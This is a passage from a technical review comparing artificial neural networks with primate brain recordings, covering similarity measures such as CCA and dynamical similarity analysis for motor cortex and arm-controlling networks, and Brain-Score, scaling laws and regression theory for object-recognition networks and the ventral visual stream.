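The striatum results could fit either account. The striatum's cells and connections differ greatly from those of motor cortex, yet activity matched equally well across animals in both regions. A developmental programme could constrain each region separately, but a common movement would also affect activity in both. The recurrent networks do show that something beyond behaviour is necessary. This additional factor could be the general preference for simple dynamics, which improved the match in the 2015 study and need not be specific to a species. Recordings from animals with different motor circuits but similar limbs and movements would better test the genetic explanation.

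### Later comparisons

Since 2023, researchers have extended alignment to other animals and brain areas. Safaie and colleagues had expected frontal areas to align less well, because an animal's motivation and attention affect them. In *Neuronal tuning to threat exposure remains stable in the mouse prefrontal cortex* (2024), researchers suspended mice by the tail. Models trained on one mouse could predict whether another was struggling or immobile, and changes in its speed. They were about as accurate across mice as within one. Predictions failed when the researchers aligned the signals with a random rotation or shifted them in time. Shifting the signals in time leaves them just as smooth, so this control tests whether smoothness alone could explain the predictions.

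*From Signals to Trajectories* (2026) aligned magnetic or electrical recordings taken outside the heads of human participants. The researchers used a Procrustes rotation to fit each person's average response across all conditions to a common template. The rotation did not use condition labels, so the alignment could not have come from matching conditions. Classification across people was better than a baseline that used the sensor signals directly, but the scores were modest, at 0.435 with three classes and 0.648 with two.

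The need to match conditions is a limitation. Jiang, Sheng and colleagues object in *Extracting task-relevant preserved dynamics from contrastive aligned neural recordings* that existing tools often divide continuous behaviour into categories. They also say that extracting dynamics shared between subjects is still challenging.

A high CCA score between two animals does not establish that their circuits work alike, because areas with different roles in the same brain can also score highly. *Hierarchy between forelimb premotor and primary motor cortices* (2025) recorded both areas at once in six mice as they reached. The two areas' activity was highly similar under CCA, although they influence each other unequally.

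In *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap*, Bu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used comparisons between monkey recordings as the standard for several networks that control a simulated arm. All the networks came close to this standard on the first three canonical correlations but fell clearly below it from the fourth onwards. Averaging the top four, as in the comparisons between monkeys, would therefore have hidden most of the difference between the networks and the animals. Bu and colleagues instead used the area under the curve of all ten correlations.

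## Networks that control a simulated arm

Sussillo and colleagues gave their 2015 networks the correct muscle activity to copy, and the networks' output did not move an arm. A monkey has to find muscle commands that bring its hand to the target, and its brain receives signals from the moving arm throughout the reach. Newer models therefore have the network control a simulated arm. Two groups have compared such networks with monkey motor cortex, and they explain the best matches differently. One group credits reinforcement learning, but the other got close matches from supervised learning after training the networks more broadly on reaching.

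### From muscle commands to movement

Both groups used MotorNet, software that Codol, Michaels and colleagues (2024) describe in *MotorNet, a Python toolbox for controlling differentiable biomechanical effectors*. Its standard arm moves in a horizontal plane and has two joints and six muscles. One pair of muscles bends and straightens the shoulder, another does the same for the elbow, and a third pair crosses both joints.

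At each time step, the network sends a command to every muscle. The muscle's activation follows the command with a lag, and its force depends on its activation, length and speed. How strongly the force turns a joint depends on the muscle's leverage, which changes with the arm's posture. After the arm moves, the network receives the hand's new position (a stand-in for vision) and the length and velocity of each muscle (a stand-in for proprioception, the sense of where the limbs are). Researchers can delay these signals and add noise to them.

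The same command can move the hand differently depending on the arm's posture. Many patterns of muscle activity can produce the same reach, and training determines which one the network uses.

In supervised learning, an algorithm calculates how a small change in each connection weight would change the error, then adjusts all the weights to reduce it. When the network controls an arm, the algorithm must also calculate how a command early in the reach affects the hand's later movement. Most earlier simulators did not allow this, so researchers had to use reinforcement learning or train a second network to imitate the arm. In reinforcement learning, the network tries varied commands and receives a score, and training makes high-scoring commands more likely. MotorNet works with both supervised and reinforcement learning because its arm is differentiable, which lets the algorithm trace the error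 back through the muscles and joints. A 50-unit network learned centre-out reaches by supervised learning in about 13 minutes on a desktop computer.

Researchers have also compared neural recordings with networks that control more complex simulated bodies. *Embodied sensorimotor control* (Almani, Lazzari and colleagues, 2025) reviews work on a virtual rat whose network learned to copy the movements of real rats. The network's activity fitted recordings from motor cortex and the striatum better than representational models did. In *Imitation learning of dexterous hand control uncovers muscle-level representations*, the activity of a network controlling a 39-muscle hand explained the responses of single neurons in motor and somatosensory cortex.

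### The same path under different rules

CCA and Procrustes distance compare the states that two systems pass through, not the rules that take each system from one state to the next. For example, suppose two systems each have a single variable $x$. One keeps its whole state at each step and adds its input, $x_{t+1} = x_t + u_t$, while the other halves its state before adding its input, $x_{t+1} = 0.5x_t + u_t$. With suitable inputs, both follow the same path.

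| System | Inputs | Path | Path after a push of 0.4 at the second point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its state | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0, 1.4, 2.4, 3.4 |
| Loses half its state | 1, 1.5, 2 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0, 1.4, 2.2, 3.1 |

The undisturbed paths have a canonical correlation of 1 and a Procrustes distance of 0, but the effect of the push lasts indefinitely in the first system and halves at every step in the second. In a brain, random fluctuations act as such pushes on every trial. Averaging over trials removes these fluctuations, and so removes most of the evidence about the rule that governs the activity.

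Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Geometry*, introduced dynamical similarity analysis (DSA) to compare the rules themselves. It has three main steps.

*Delay embedding.* A single measurement may not determine what happens next. A photograph of a pendulum at its lowest point does not show which way it is swinging, but two photographs in quick succession do. DSA therefore combines the activity at each moment with the activity at several earlier moments, taken at equal intervals:

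$$h_t = (x_t,\, x_{t-1},\, \ldots,\, x_{t-p+1}).$$

A theorem of Floris Takens implies that enough time-delayed copies of a partial recording, such as one from an electrode array, can usually recover the full state of a system.

*A linear operator.* DSA reduces the delayed data to $r$ components of equal variance, $v_t$, and uses regression to find the matrix $A$ that best predicts the next step:

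$$v_{t+1} \approx A\,v_t.$$

Neural dynamics are not linear, but adding coordinates can make a nonlinear system linear. Take $x_{t+1} = ax_t$ and $y_{t+1} = by_t + cx_t^2$, where the squared term makes the second equation nonlinear. If we add $z = x^2$ as a third coordinate, then $z_{t+1} = a^2z_t$ and $y_{t+1} = by_t + cz_t$, so the whole system is linear. Bernard Koopman showed in 1931 that such a linear description exists more generally, although it may need infinitely many coordinates. DSA uses delays to approximate this description with a finite number of coordinates.

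*Comparison up to rotation.* The same dynamics can produce different matrices in different coordinates. If $w = Cv$ for a rotation or reflection $C$, then $w$ evolves under $CAC^T$. DSA searches for the $C$ that brings the two matrices closest together:

$$d(A_x, A_y) = \min_{C^TC = I}\|A_x - C A_y C^T\|_F.$$

Ostrow and colleagues usually report the angle between the aligned matrices, which ranges from 0 to $\pi$. Unlike CCA, DSA does not require the rows of the two response matrices to correspond, so it can compare recordings in which no two trials contain the same movements.

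One test of DSA used three kinds of noisy network that resemble the example in the table. One kind had two stable states, one could hold any value along a line, and one always decayed to a single point. The inputs were chosen so that all three had indistinguishable average trajectories. A simple classifier using DSA distances between single-trial data identified the kind of network almost perfectly, whereas Procrustes distances between the average trajectories could not separate them.

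They also trained 240 networks of various designs to remember the latest pulse on each of three channels. All the networks solved the task with eight stable states arranged like the corners of a cube. Procrustes distance separated the networks according to their design, but their DSA distances were close to zero, as they should be for networks that share a mechanism.

### When DSA can mislead

DSA's results depend on how many delays and components the researcher chooses. *Comparing noisy neural population dynamics using optimal transport distances* (2024) repeats the test with three systems and finds that DSA separates them when these settings are well chosen but can fail otherwise. DSA also does not distinguish systems that differ only in how noisy they are.

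Inputs are a more serious problem for a network with an arm. If a network keeps half its state at each step and feedback from the arm adds 0.4 times that state, the fitted rule will be $x_{t+1} = 0.9x_t$. DSA cannot determine how much of the 0.9 comes from the network. Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2025), in *InputDSA*, fit a separate matrix for the inputs,

$$x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t,$$

and compare both matrices. In simulations with 20 variables, of which only two were observed, they scored how well each method grouped systems with the same internal dynamics, where 1 is best. Ordinary DSA scored 0.60 in an example and the new method 0.94. The method can also use substitutes for the true inputs, such as measured behaviour, provided they are similar enough.

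Ostrow and colleagues present DSA as a measure of how far two systems are from being conjugate. Two systems are conjugate if relabelling the states of one, without merging any, turns its rule into the other's. In *Beyond DSA*, Godara, Tay and Mattar (2026) show that a DSA distance, whether small or large, does not establish whether two systems are conjugate. DSA can match systems that are not conjugate, because some rotations do not correspond to any relabelling of states. It can also separate conjugate systems, because a valid relabelling need not act as a rotation. They demonstrate the second failure by bending the state space of a simple one-variable system, which changed the DSA distances even though the bent system was still conjugate to the original.

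Their alternative searches only over relabellings. In their tests, they gave it a set of candidates that included the correct one, which nobody could do when comparing a monkey with a network. DSA gives its components equal variance, so it tolerates a linear stretch of the data as long as no components are discarded. The objection therefore matters most for nonlinear relabellings and for data from which many components have been discarded.

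### Reinforcement and supervised learning

In *Brain-like neural dynamics for behavioral control develop through reinforcement learning*, Codol, Krishna and colleagues (2025; first released in 2024) used MotorNet to test whether the learning method affects how closely networks resemble motor cortex. They trained recurrent networks to control a model of a primate arm, some by supervised learning and some by reinforcement learning, and compared them with recordings from monkeys making the same movements. Both groups of networks had the same objective, so they did not differ simply in how good performance was defined.

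In the revised preprint of *Brain-like neural dynamics*, only the networks trained by reinforcement matched the monkeys in both geometry, measured with CCA, and dynamics. The team's earlier conference abstract claimed only that these networks matched "best", which is weaker because the better of two candidates can still match a monkey much less closely than another monkey would.

Codol (2025) also reports that the resemblance appeared only when the networks controlled an arm with realistic biomechanics. This fits the idea that part of what CCA and DSA detect in motor cortex comes from the problem of moving a particular arm. It also means that a comparison of learning methods on a simplified limb could have missed the effect.

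The two learning methods produced networks that responded differently to disturbances. The researchers followed each network's fixed points as its inputs changed during the reach, and measured how small deviations from them changed. Nearly all deviations shrank in the supervised networks, but many stayed about the same size in the reinforcement-trained networks. A deviation multiplied by 0.9 at each step falls to 12% of its original size after 20 steps, while one multiplied by 0.99 is still at 82%.

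The Lyapunov exponent measures this over longer periods. If the distance between two nearby states grows or shrinks as $e^{\lambda t}$, the exponent is $\lambda$. A positive value indicates chaos, and a negative value means that disturbances die out. The exponents of the reinforcement-trained networks were close to zero, which researchers call the edge of chaos, while those of the supervised networks were clearly negative.

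In the 2015 study, the network that matched poorly had started out chaotic, and penalties that simplified its dynamics improved the match. Codol and colleagues found that networks can also be too orderly. Both results can be true if motor cortex dynamics fall between these extremes, but the networks differ in too many other ways to show where.

The team then changed the forces on the arm and let the networks adapt. Over the short term, the reinforcement-trained networks adapted similarly to the monkeys, but the supervised networks did not. This evidence is valuable because it does not rely on a similarity score.

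However, it does not show that monkeys learn to reach by reinforcement. The recordings come from animals that already knew how to reach, and another learning method might lead to the same dynamics. Reinforcement learning also makes a network explore by issuing varied commands, which move the arm through postures and speeds that a supervised network may seldom encounter. This broader experience could account for some of the benefit.

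### Networks that could already reach

Laboratory monkeys have years of experience reaching for things before they first see a centre-out task. In *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap*, Bu and colleagues examined whether this experience matters by giving networks practice at general reaching before testing them on laboratory tasks. They used only supervised learning.

Each network had 100 recurrent units, 80 excitatory and 20 inhibitory. It received 14 feedback signals from the arm and 12 signals from a small separate network that processed the target and the go cue. In pretraining, the network learned to move the hand along the smoothest possible path between any two points on a grid that covered the workspace. The spacing of the grid varied, with 25, 15 or 8 points. The pretrained networks could perform the centre-out task without further training. For comparison,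 other networks were trained only on centre-out reaches, either from one starting point over one distance or in 12 versions with different starting points and distances.

The recordings came from five sessions in each of two monkeys, C and M. The CCA score is the area under the curve of the ten canonical correlations, so its maximum is 9 or 10 depending on how the area is calculated. DSA is a distance, so lower values mean a closer match.

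| System compared with the recordings | CCA area, monkey C | CCA area, monkey M | DSA distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monkey recordings | 7.40 | 7.27 | – |
| Pretrained, 25 points | 7.54 | 7.15 | 0.032 |
| Pretrained, 15 points | 7.46 | 7.13 | 0.047 |
| Pretrained, 8 points | 7.06 | 6.64 | 0.052 |
| Centre-out only, 12 versions | 6.92 | 6.46 | 0.076 (mean of both centre-out groups) |
| Centre-out only, one version | 6.24 | 5.85 | |

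All the networks did well on the first three canonical correlations, but their scores over all ten differed. The networks pretrained on 25 points did not differ significantly from the monkey standard, while both groups trained only on the centre-out task scored below it. The mean DSA distance was 0.045 for all pretrained networks.

Bu and colleagues describe the pretrained networks as nearly identical to the real data, but the CCA comparison favours the networks because they ran without noise, while both sides of a comparison between recordings contain it. With the reliability of 0.75 from the earlier noise-ceiling example, a noiseless copy of the signal would correlate with a recording at 0.87, but two recordings would correlate at only 0.75. A network can therefore match a monkey recording as well as another monkey recording does while still missing part of the signal.

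The data also contain few independent samples, about 40 for eight one-second reaches by the rule of thumb used for the earlier reaching studies. With that many samples, two unrelated ten-dimensional signals would have a mean squared canonical correlation of about 0.26. This chance level applies to every network in the table, so it affects the absolute scores more than the ranking.

The small DSA values are hard to interpret because the researchers do not report a distance between monkeys for comparison. They divide the distance between the two matrices by the sum of the matrices' sizes, so their values are not on the same scale as the angles Ostrow and colleagues use. The short time step also makes the distances small. Activity sampled every 10 ms changes little from one step to the next, so any smooth system has a matrix close to the identity. For example, if one oscillator turns once per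 second and another turns twice, they turn by 3.6° and 7.2° in 10 ms, and their distance on this scale is $\sin(1.8°)$, or 0.031. The best pretrained network has about the same score, even though one oscillator is twice as fast as the other.

For the centre-out task, the researchers averaged the recordings over trials, which removes most of the fluctuations that would reveal how motor cortex responds to a disturbance. Their version of DSA also does not separate the network's own dynamics from the effects of its 26 inputs, so the distances may partly reflect how similar the systems' inputs are.

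The ranking of the networks is more informative than the values, and it was broadly the same in CCA and DSA. Among both the pretrained and the centre-out networks, those with more varied training matched the neural recordings more closely. The paper attributes the trend among the pretrained networks to denser recurrent connections, but "dense" and "sparse" refer to the spacing of the training grid, and the researchers did not vary how densely the units were connected. The networks trained on eight points also reached less accurately, which may explain some of their lower score.

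The result was similar for a second task, in which a monkey reached to a series of random targets, each appearing as soon as the monkey touched the previous one. The researchers froze the pretrained networks' recurrent weights and retrained only the part that processed the instructions. These networks had DSA distances of 0.055 to 0.071 from the recordings, compared with 0.101 for networks trained on the task from scratch.

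### The double reach

The order reversed when two targets appeared together and the monkey had to reach to both in sequence. Networks trained from scratch on this task had DSA distances of 0.025 with varied training and 0.049 with a single version of the task. The pretrained networks ranged from 0.067 to 0.100. The networks trained from scratch also matched the neural recordings better by CCA.

Bu and colleagues then reversed the test, freezing the recurrent weights of the double-reach networks and adapting the remaining weights to the centre-out task. The network that had matched best on double reaches now matched less closely than the other double-reach network, with distances of 0.088 for monkey C and 0.092 for monkey M. A good match on one task therefore does not guarantee a good match on another, even when the recurrent weights are the same.

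The researchers conclude that single and double reaches rely on different mechanisms in motor cortex, but they also discuss evidence that complicates this view. In human brain scans, the activity pattern in primary motor cortex during a sequence of movements looks like a combination of the patterns for the separate movements, while premotor and parietal areas carry information about the sequence as a whole.

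Another, simpler explanation is that freezing the recurrent weights caused the poor match. The pretrained networks had learned to reach one target at a time, and their recurrent weights stayed frozen while they learned to reach two in sequence. Networks trained from scratch could reorganise their recurrent connections around the sequence. In the random-target task, a new instruction arrived for each reach, so the frozen weights limited the networks less. Retraining all the weights of a pretrained network on double reaches would show whether the pretraining or the freezing caused the poor match.

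### Learning rule or experience

The two groups' results do not strictly contradict each other. Codol and colleagues varied the learning method, while Bu and colleagues varied the experience of networks that were all trained with supervised learning. If the pretrained networks' close matches prove reliable, reinforcement learning is not necessary for a good similarity score, though it could still improve the score when experience is equal.

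We cannot settle this from the scores, because the studies did not all use the same networks, recordings and analysis steps. The requirements set in supervised training also differed. Bu and colleagues prescribed a smooth path and speed for the hand and penalised jerky movement and muscle force, all of which could make the network's dynamics more like a monkey's.

Their networks received feedback from the arm with no delay, but by their estimate the real delays are roughly 50 to 150 ms for vision and 30 to 50 ms for proprioception. A network with instant feedback can react to errors that a brain would have to predict. Other supervised models include delays. For example, the 40 networks in *A context-free model of savings in motor learning* received visual feedback after 70 ms and proprioceptive feedback after 20 ms.

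A better test would train four groups of networks with the same design, arm, delays and objective. Two groups would learn by reinforcement and two by supervision. In each pair, one group would practise reaches across the whole workspace and the other only centre-out reaches. If the learning method determines how well the networks match neural recordings, reinforcement should improve the match for both kinds of practice. If experience determines it, broad practice should improve the match under both methods, with little difference between them.

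A fifth group of networks could test whether exploration explains the benefit of reinforcement. These networks would learn by supervision but start their movements from the postures and speeds that the reinforcement-trained networks had reached while exploring. If their scores rose to match those of the reinforcement-trained networks, the benefit would come from the range of experience rather than the reward. The researchers would need to compare single trials, account for the feedback with a method such as InputDSA, and include the distances between different monkeys' neural recordings as a standard.

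Two smaller tests need no new recordings. The first would be to calculate the Lyapunov exponents of the pretrained networks, whose internal workings Bu and colleagues did not analyse. Exponents near zero would suggest that broad supervised practice and reinforcement lead to the same kind of dynamics. The second would be to give the pretrained networks the adaptation task that separated the two learning methods in Codol and colleagues' work.

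Identifying how monkeys learn would require recordings made during learning. Ostrow and colleagues showed that this could work in principle. They applied DSA to statistics of the weights and activity of image-recognition networks during training, and a simple classifier then identified, with 88.5% accuracy, which of four learning rules a network had used. For reaching, the recordings would have to begin before the animal could reach well, long before it starts a centre-out task.

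## Object recognition networks and the monkey visual system

A monkey and a network can both view thousands of pictures, so vision studies can collect far more independent samples than studies of reaching, which compare activity moment by moment and get only a few from each movement. Researchers usually average each neuron's response to a picture over a fraction of a second, so each row of a response matrix stands for one picture. They have mostly used RSA and linear predictivity rather than CCA. Networks trained to recognise objects predicted the responses of visual neurons better than any earlier model, and for some years the networks that recognised objects best also predicted these responses best. That link has since weakened, and researchers disagree about how to interpret accurate predictions.

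### From V1 to inferior temporal cortex

Monkeys and humans recognise objects using a chain of brain areas called the ventral visual stream, which runs from V1 through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT). A typical V1 neuron responds to an edge at a particular angle in a small part of the scene. Barrett and colleagues describe how neurons further along the stream respond to larger parts of the scene and to more complex features, and are less affected by changes in viewing conditions. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel proposed that "complex" cells in V1 get their properties by combining the outputs of "simple" cells. Later models extended this idea to the higher areas, according to *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* (2014).

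In *Neural population geometry*, Chung and Abbott (2021) describe a widely held hypothesis that the ventral visual stream "untangles" objects. Photographs of one dog from many angles produce a cloud of points in the space of neural responses, and photographs of a cat produce another. A weighted sum of the neurons' responses can distinguish the dog from the cat if a flat surface separates the two clouds, but not if the clouds wind around each other.

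A convolutional network is organised in a similar way. Each layer applies the same small filters at every position in the image, sets weak outputs to zero and pools neighbouring ones, and the next layer repeats these steps on the result. This resemblance made the networks natural candidates for a model of the ventral stream. They can also recognise objects, which a full model of IT would have to do.

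### Three founding comparisons

Kriegeskorte, Mur and colleagues (2008), in *Matching Categorical Object Representations in Inferior Temporal Cortex of Man and Monkey*, showed how to compare systems whose units do not correspond. They used RSA to compare recordings from 674 IT neurons in two monkeys with functional MRI scans of IT in four people, all for the same 92 pictures. The correlation between the two species' tables of 4,186 distances was 0.49. In both species, animate and inanimate objects formed separate clusters, and faces and bodies formed clusters within the animate group. The distances also matched within categories, so the correlation was not due to the broad divisions alone. The pictures became a standard set. For example, *Human Object-Similarity Judgments Reflect and Transcend the Primate-IT Object Representation* used them to compare IT with people's judgments of similarity.

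Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte (2014), in *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation*, applied the same test to 37 model representations. These included hand-designed computer vision features, models built to imitate the ventral stream, and the layers of a deep convolutional network trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs. RSA suited this collection because the models had between 99 and 2,904,000 units, and fitting a regression for each would have required much more data.

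The deep network matched IT best, and its later layers matched human IT better than its earlier ones. Its last layers came close to the noise ceiling for human IT but did not reach it. The researchers could not estimate a ceiling for monkey IT because they had data from only two monkeys. IT places human and animal faces in one cluster, but none of the models without labelled training data did. To close the remaining gap, the researchers trained three classifiers on the network's features to separate animate from inanimate objects, faces from everything else, and bodies from everything else. They combined these with the network's layers, using weights fitted to the brain data, and the combination reached the ceiling on pictures left out of the fit.

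This last step is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers already knew that those three divisions dominate IT and added them by hand. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of labels, because the deep network had more layers and far more training data than the other models. Later work removed this confound, and networks trained without labels now match visual cortex about as well as supervised ones.

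Yamins, Hong and colleagues used linear predictivity in *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex* (2014). They recorded from 168 sites in monkey IT while the monkeys viewed 5,760 pictures of objects in eight categories, pasted onto unrelated backgrounds. The objects varied in position, size and orientation, which makes recognition hard for simple models. The team generated thousands of small convolutional networks, each defined by 57 settings such as layer count and filter size, and measured how well each network classified the pictures and predicted responses at the IT sites.

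Networks that classified objects better also predicted responses in inferior temporal (IT) cortex better. The correlation was 0.55 among 2,016 networks with random settings and 0.78 among 2,043 whose settings the team had tuned for classification. The best network tuned for classification predicted IT responses as well as the best of another 1,876 tuned directly to predict them. Classification accuracy correlated with the neural fit much more strongly than any single setting did.

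The team then used pictures of different objects to search for a more accurate model, and arrived at a four-layer network that classified the test pictures about as well as people do. Its top layer predicted 48.5% of the explainable variance in IT (the variance left after allowing for noise), almost twice as much as the best earlier model. Its middle layers matched V4 best. Yamins and colleagues also tested a hypothetical observer that knew only each picture's category. It predicted IT less well than the network did, so the network's success did not come from category labels alone.

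Later studies, which *STSBench* summarises, confirmed that the order of the layers matches the order of the visual areas. Architecture alone may not be enough to produce this match. In *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks*, the layer that best predicted V4 was higher than the layer that best predicted V1 for most training tasks, but in an untrained network with the same architecture, the same layer best predicted both areas.

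### Brain-Score

By the late 2010s, many networks had good results on at least one data set, but research groups scored them differently. Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues released Brain-Score in 2018 as a common set of tests with a public ranking. *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (Gokce and Schrimpf, 2024) used a version with four neural tests and one behavioural test.

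| Test | Pictures | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | 315 textures | 102 neurons |
| V2 | 315 textures | 103 neurons |
| V4 | 2,560 objects | 88 recording sites |
| IT | 2,560 objects | 168 recording sites |
| Behaviour | 240 objects | Primates' confusions between objects |

For each brain area, the score measures how well one network layer linearly predicts the neural responses, averaged over ten splits that each hold out 10% of the pictures. For behaviour, a classifier learns to name objects from the network's features, and the score measures whether it confuses the same objects as the animals or people do. Each score is divided by its noise ceiling, and the overall score is the average of the results.

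*Integrative Benchmarking to Advance Neurally Mechanistic Models of Human Intelligence* (2020) argues that many models tie on any one experiment but few can do well on all experiments at once, so each new data set rules out more models. A model also has to accept images as input, which excludes verbal theories that make no prediction for a given photograph. Some of the data are private, so nobody can tune a model to them.

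The average can hide a poor IT score when the V1 score is good. Researchers also represent each brain area by the network layer that fits it best. Gokce and Schrimpf chose layers using the same data they used for scoring, which could inflate the results, but their scores agreed almost perfectly with those on Brain-Score's private data.

### Accuracy and neural fit part ways

The early Brain-Score results seemed to extend the 2014 finding. Accuracy on ImageNet, a test with photographs from 1,000 categories, correlated with IT predictivity at 0.92. Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023) point out in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* that even in these results, the correlation was weaker among the most accurate networks.

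Linsley and colleagues tested 135 networks on recordings from face-selective parts of IT in two monkeys. Each monkey saw 14 photographs, shifted from trial to trial so that the neurons responded to different parts of them. Networks that were more accurate on ImageNet predicted the neurons' responses less well. A small network with 74.3% accuracy predicted them as well as a much larger one with 84.9%. Shifting the photographs also let the researchers see where in the images the predictions went wrong. The neurons responded to faces, to other objects and to cues that accompany faces, while the best-fitting units of the larger network responded strongly to backgrounds.

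Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, extended the analysis to hundreds of networks. On Brain-Score's IT data, the fit improved with ImageNet accuracy up to about 70%, where networks explained roughly half of the neural variance, and declined at higher accuracies. A network from 2023 classified photographs more accurately than people do, but it predicted IT responses in the face-patch recordings no better than a small network from 2019. Higher accuracy and more training data were associated with a better fit among the less accurate networks, but no feature of the design or training that the team examined explained the differences among the more accurate ones.

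A highly accurate network can still predict IT well. Linsley and colleagues had an online game in which people marked the parts of a picture they considered important for recognising the object. In the 2023 study, the researchers trained six networks to classify ImageNet images while relying on those parts, and these networks predicted IT significantly better than any of the others. This suggests that, for predicting IT, the features a network learns to use matter more than its accuracy.

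The networks in these studies came from many laboratories and differed in many ways at once. Gokce and Schrimpf trained more than 600 networks themselves, varying size, architecture and the number of training images. They fitted a curve for how each score depends on $C$, the computation used in training, in units of $10^{13}$ operations:

$$S_{\text{neural}} = 0.48 - 0.55\,C^{-0.16}, \qquad S_{\text{behaviour}} = 1 - 1.4\,C^{-0.06}.$$

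The neural score levels off at 0.48. This score averages several areas, so its closeness to the 48.5% of 2014 is a coincidence. The behavioural score has no ceiling below 1, but each tenfold increase in computation removes only about 13% of the remaining gap to 1. A score of 0.9 would therefore take around $10^{32}$ operations, far outside the range of the data behind the curve. Extra training images helped more than extra units, and scores rose more for IT than for V1. Convolutional networks already had fairly high neural scores before any training. Networks with less built-in structure started lower and caught up as the training data grew.

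In the newest large comparison, *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026) found the same levelling off in all eight data sets, which included human brain scans and recordings from outside the head. But among networks with at least 40% accuracy, neural fit still correlated with accuracy, at 0.67 for those trained on ImageNet and 0.72 for those trained on Ecoset, a collection of images of everyday objects.

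The conflict with the 2025 result is smaller than it appears, because a range that starts at 40% accuracy includes many networks below the 70% turning point, where both groups find that fit improves. Linsley and colleagues also drew their trend through the best-fitting networks at each level of accuracy, whereas a correlation uses all of them. There is strong evidence across laboratories, architectures and kinds of recording that neural fit stops improving much. The evidence that it then gets worse is weaker, because it comes from monkey IT and from networks that differ in training data and methods as well as accuracy. The large outside networks that Gokce and colleagues tested, some trained on over two billion images, followed the flattening curve.

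Increasing network size also improves the match to human brain scans only slightly. In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) trained networks of four sizes on the same 1.7 billion unlabelled images. The average correlation with the scans rose from 0.096 for the smallest network to 0.107 for one about fifty times larger, with most of the gain outside the early visual areas.

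The measure also affects whether networks seem to have room to improve. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) reports networks' scores on human brain scans relative to how well one brain matches another. The best networks had reached that standard by linear predictivity but not by RSA. Gokce and colleagues found that RSA and CKA scores rose with training, as linear predictivity did, but less distinctly. RSA scores for monkey IT can be low even for well-trained networks. In *Cross-Species RSA Reveals Conserved Early Visual Alignment but Divergent Higher-Area Rankings* (2026), a standard network trained on ImageNet reached a correlation of 0.25, compared with 0.07 to 0.14 for small networks trained with five different learning rules.

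### What else raises a regression score

The number of pictures used to fit the regression had the largest effect of anything Gokce and colleagues varied. Predictions kept improving roughly in proportion to the logarithm of that number. With 22,248 pictures for fitting, a linear regression reached a noise-corrected correlation of 0.80 with monkey recordings from V1, V4 and IT, and a more flexible mapping reached 0.85. A plateau such as 0.48 therefore partly reflects the size of the data set and the fitting method, and is not a fixed limit on how similar the networks are to visual cortex.

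Canatar, Feather and colleagues (2023), in *A Spectral Theory of Neural Prediction and Alignment*, worked out what determines such a score. Let $\lambda_i$ be the variance of the network's $i$-th principal component, and $W_i$ the fraction of the neurons' variance that lies along it. If a ridge regression with penalty $\alpha$ learns from $p$ pictures, the fraction of neural variance that it fails to predict on new pictures is approximately

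$$E = \sum_i W_i\,\frac{\kappa^2}{(1-\gamma)(p\lambda_i + \kappa)^2},$$

where

$$\kappa = \alpha + \kappa\sum_i\frac{\lambda_i}{p\lambda_i + \kappa}, \qquad \gamma = \sum_i\frac{p\lambda_i^2}{(p\lambda_i + \kappa)^2}.$$

The quantity $\kappa$ works as a threshold. The regression learns a component well if $p\lambda_i$ is much larger than $\kappa$ and hardly at all if it is much smaller. A network therefore scores well if the signals it shares with the neurons are among its strongest. A network with the same signals at different strengths can score worse, although a regression with unlimited data would predict the neurons equally well from either. The factor $1-\gamma$ accounts for overfitting, which increases the error.

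A simple case shows how much the result can depend on $p$. Suppose each network has equal variance along a number of directions, and the regression has no penalty. The formula then gives these values for the neural variance explained on new pictures.

| Network | Fitted on 1,000 pictures | Fitted on 10,000 pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 500 directions, containing 60% of the neurons' variance | 20% | 58% |
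| 2,000 directions, containing all of it | 50% | 100% |
| 12,500 directions, containing all of it | 8% | 80% |

The first network scores higher than the third with 1,000 pictures but lower with 10,000, so the ranking depends on the number of pictures. A ridge penalty would reduce the overfitting in the first row. Real networks also have very unequal variances, which makes the contrast less extreme.

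*High-performing neural network models of visual cortex benefit from high latent dimensionality* (Elmoznino and Bonner, 2024) reports that networks with higher effective dimensionality, usually measured by the participation ratio, tended to predict new responses better in both monkey recordings and human scans. They were also better at learning new categories. These results bear on a dispute about dimensionality, since many researchers had expected the best models of visual cortex to have few dimensions because recognition requires a network to discard irrelevant detail. The paper presents the benefit of high dimensionality as a general principle about good models of visual cortex.

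Extra dimensions in a network improve the regression's predictions if they contain neural signals that the network would otherwise lack, as in the second row of the table, and worsen them if they only spread the same signals more thinly, as in the third. The formula therefore only partly supports the objection that a network with more dimensions may predict neurons better because it offers the regression more signals to choose from, without working more like a brain. Canatar and colleagues found in real networks that several different combinations of spectrum and alignment gave equally low errors. Dimensionality alone therefore cannot explain a score, and two networks with equal scores may match the neurons in different ways.

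Conwell, Prince and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion by experiment. They compared 224 networks with human brain scans and found that networks with very different architectures and training objectives predicted brain responses almost equally well when other factors were the same. The networks' internal representations clearly differed, so the researchers suspected that the standard comparison methods are too flexible.

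### Prediction without controlled pictures

In *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) object to the whole approach. Many properties of an object occur together in ordinary photographs. An elephant's shape, for example, appears with its skin texture and often with certain backgrounds. A network that relies on texture can therefore predict the activity of a neuron that responds to shape. If the two properties correlate at 0.8 across the photographs, texture alone explains 64% of the variance in the activity of a neuron that responds only to shape. Testing on held-out photographs does not reveal the problem, because the same correlation holds there. The prediction would fail completely on pictures that combine one animal's shape with another's texture.

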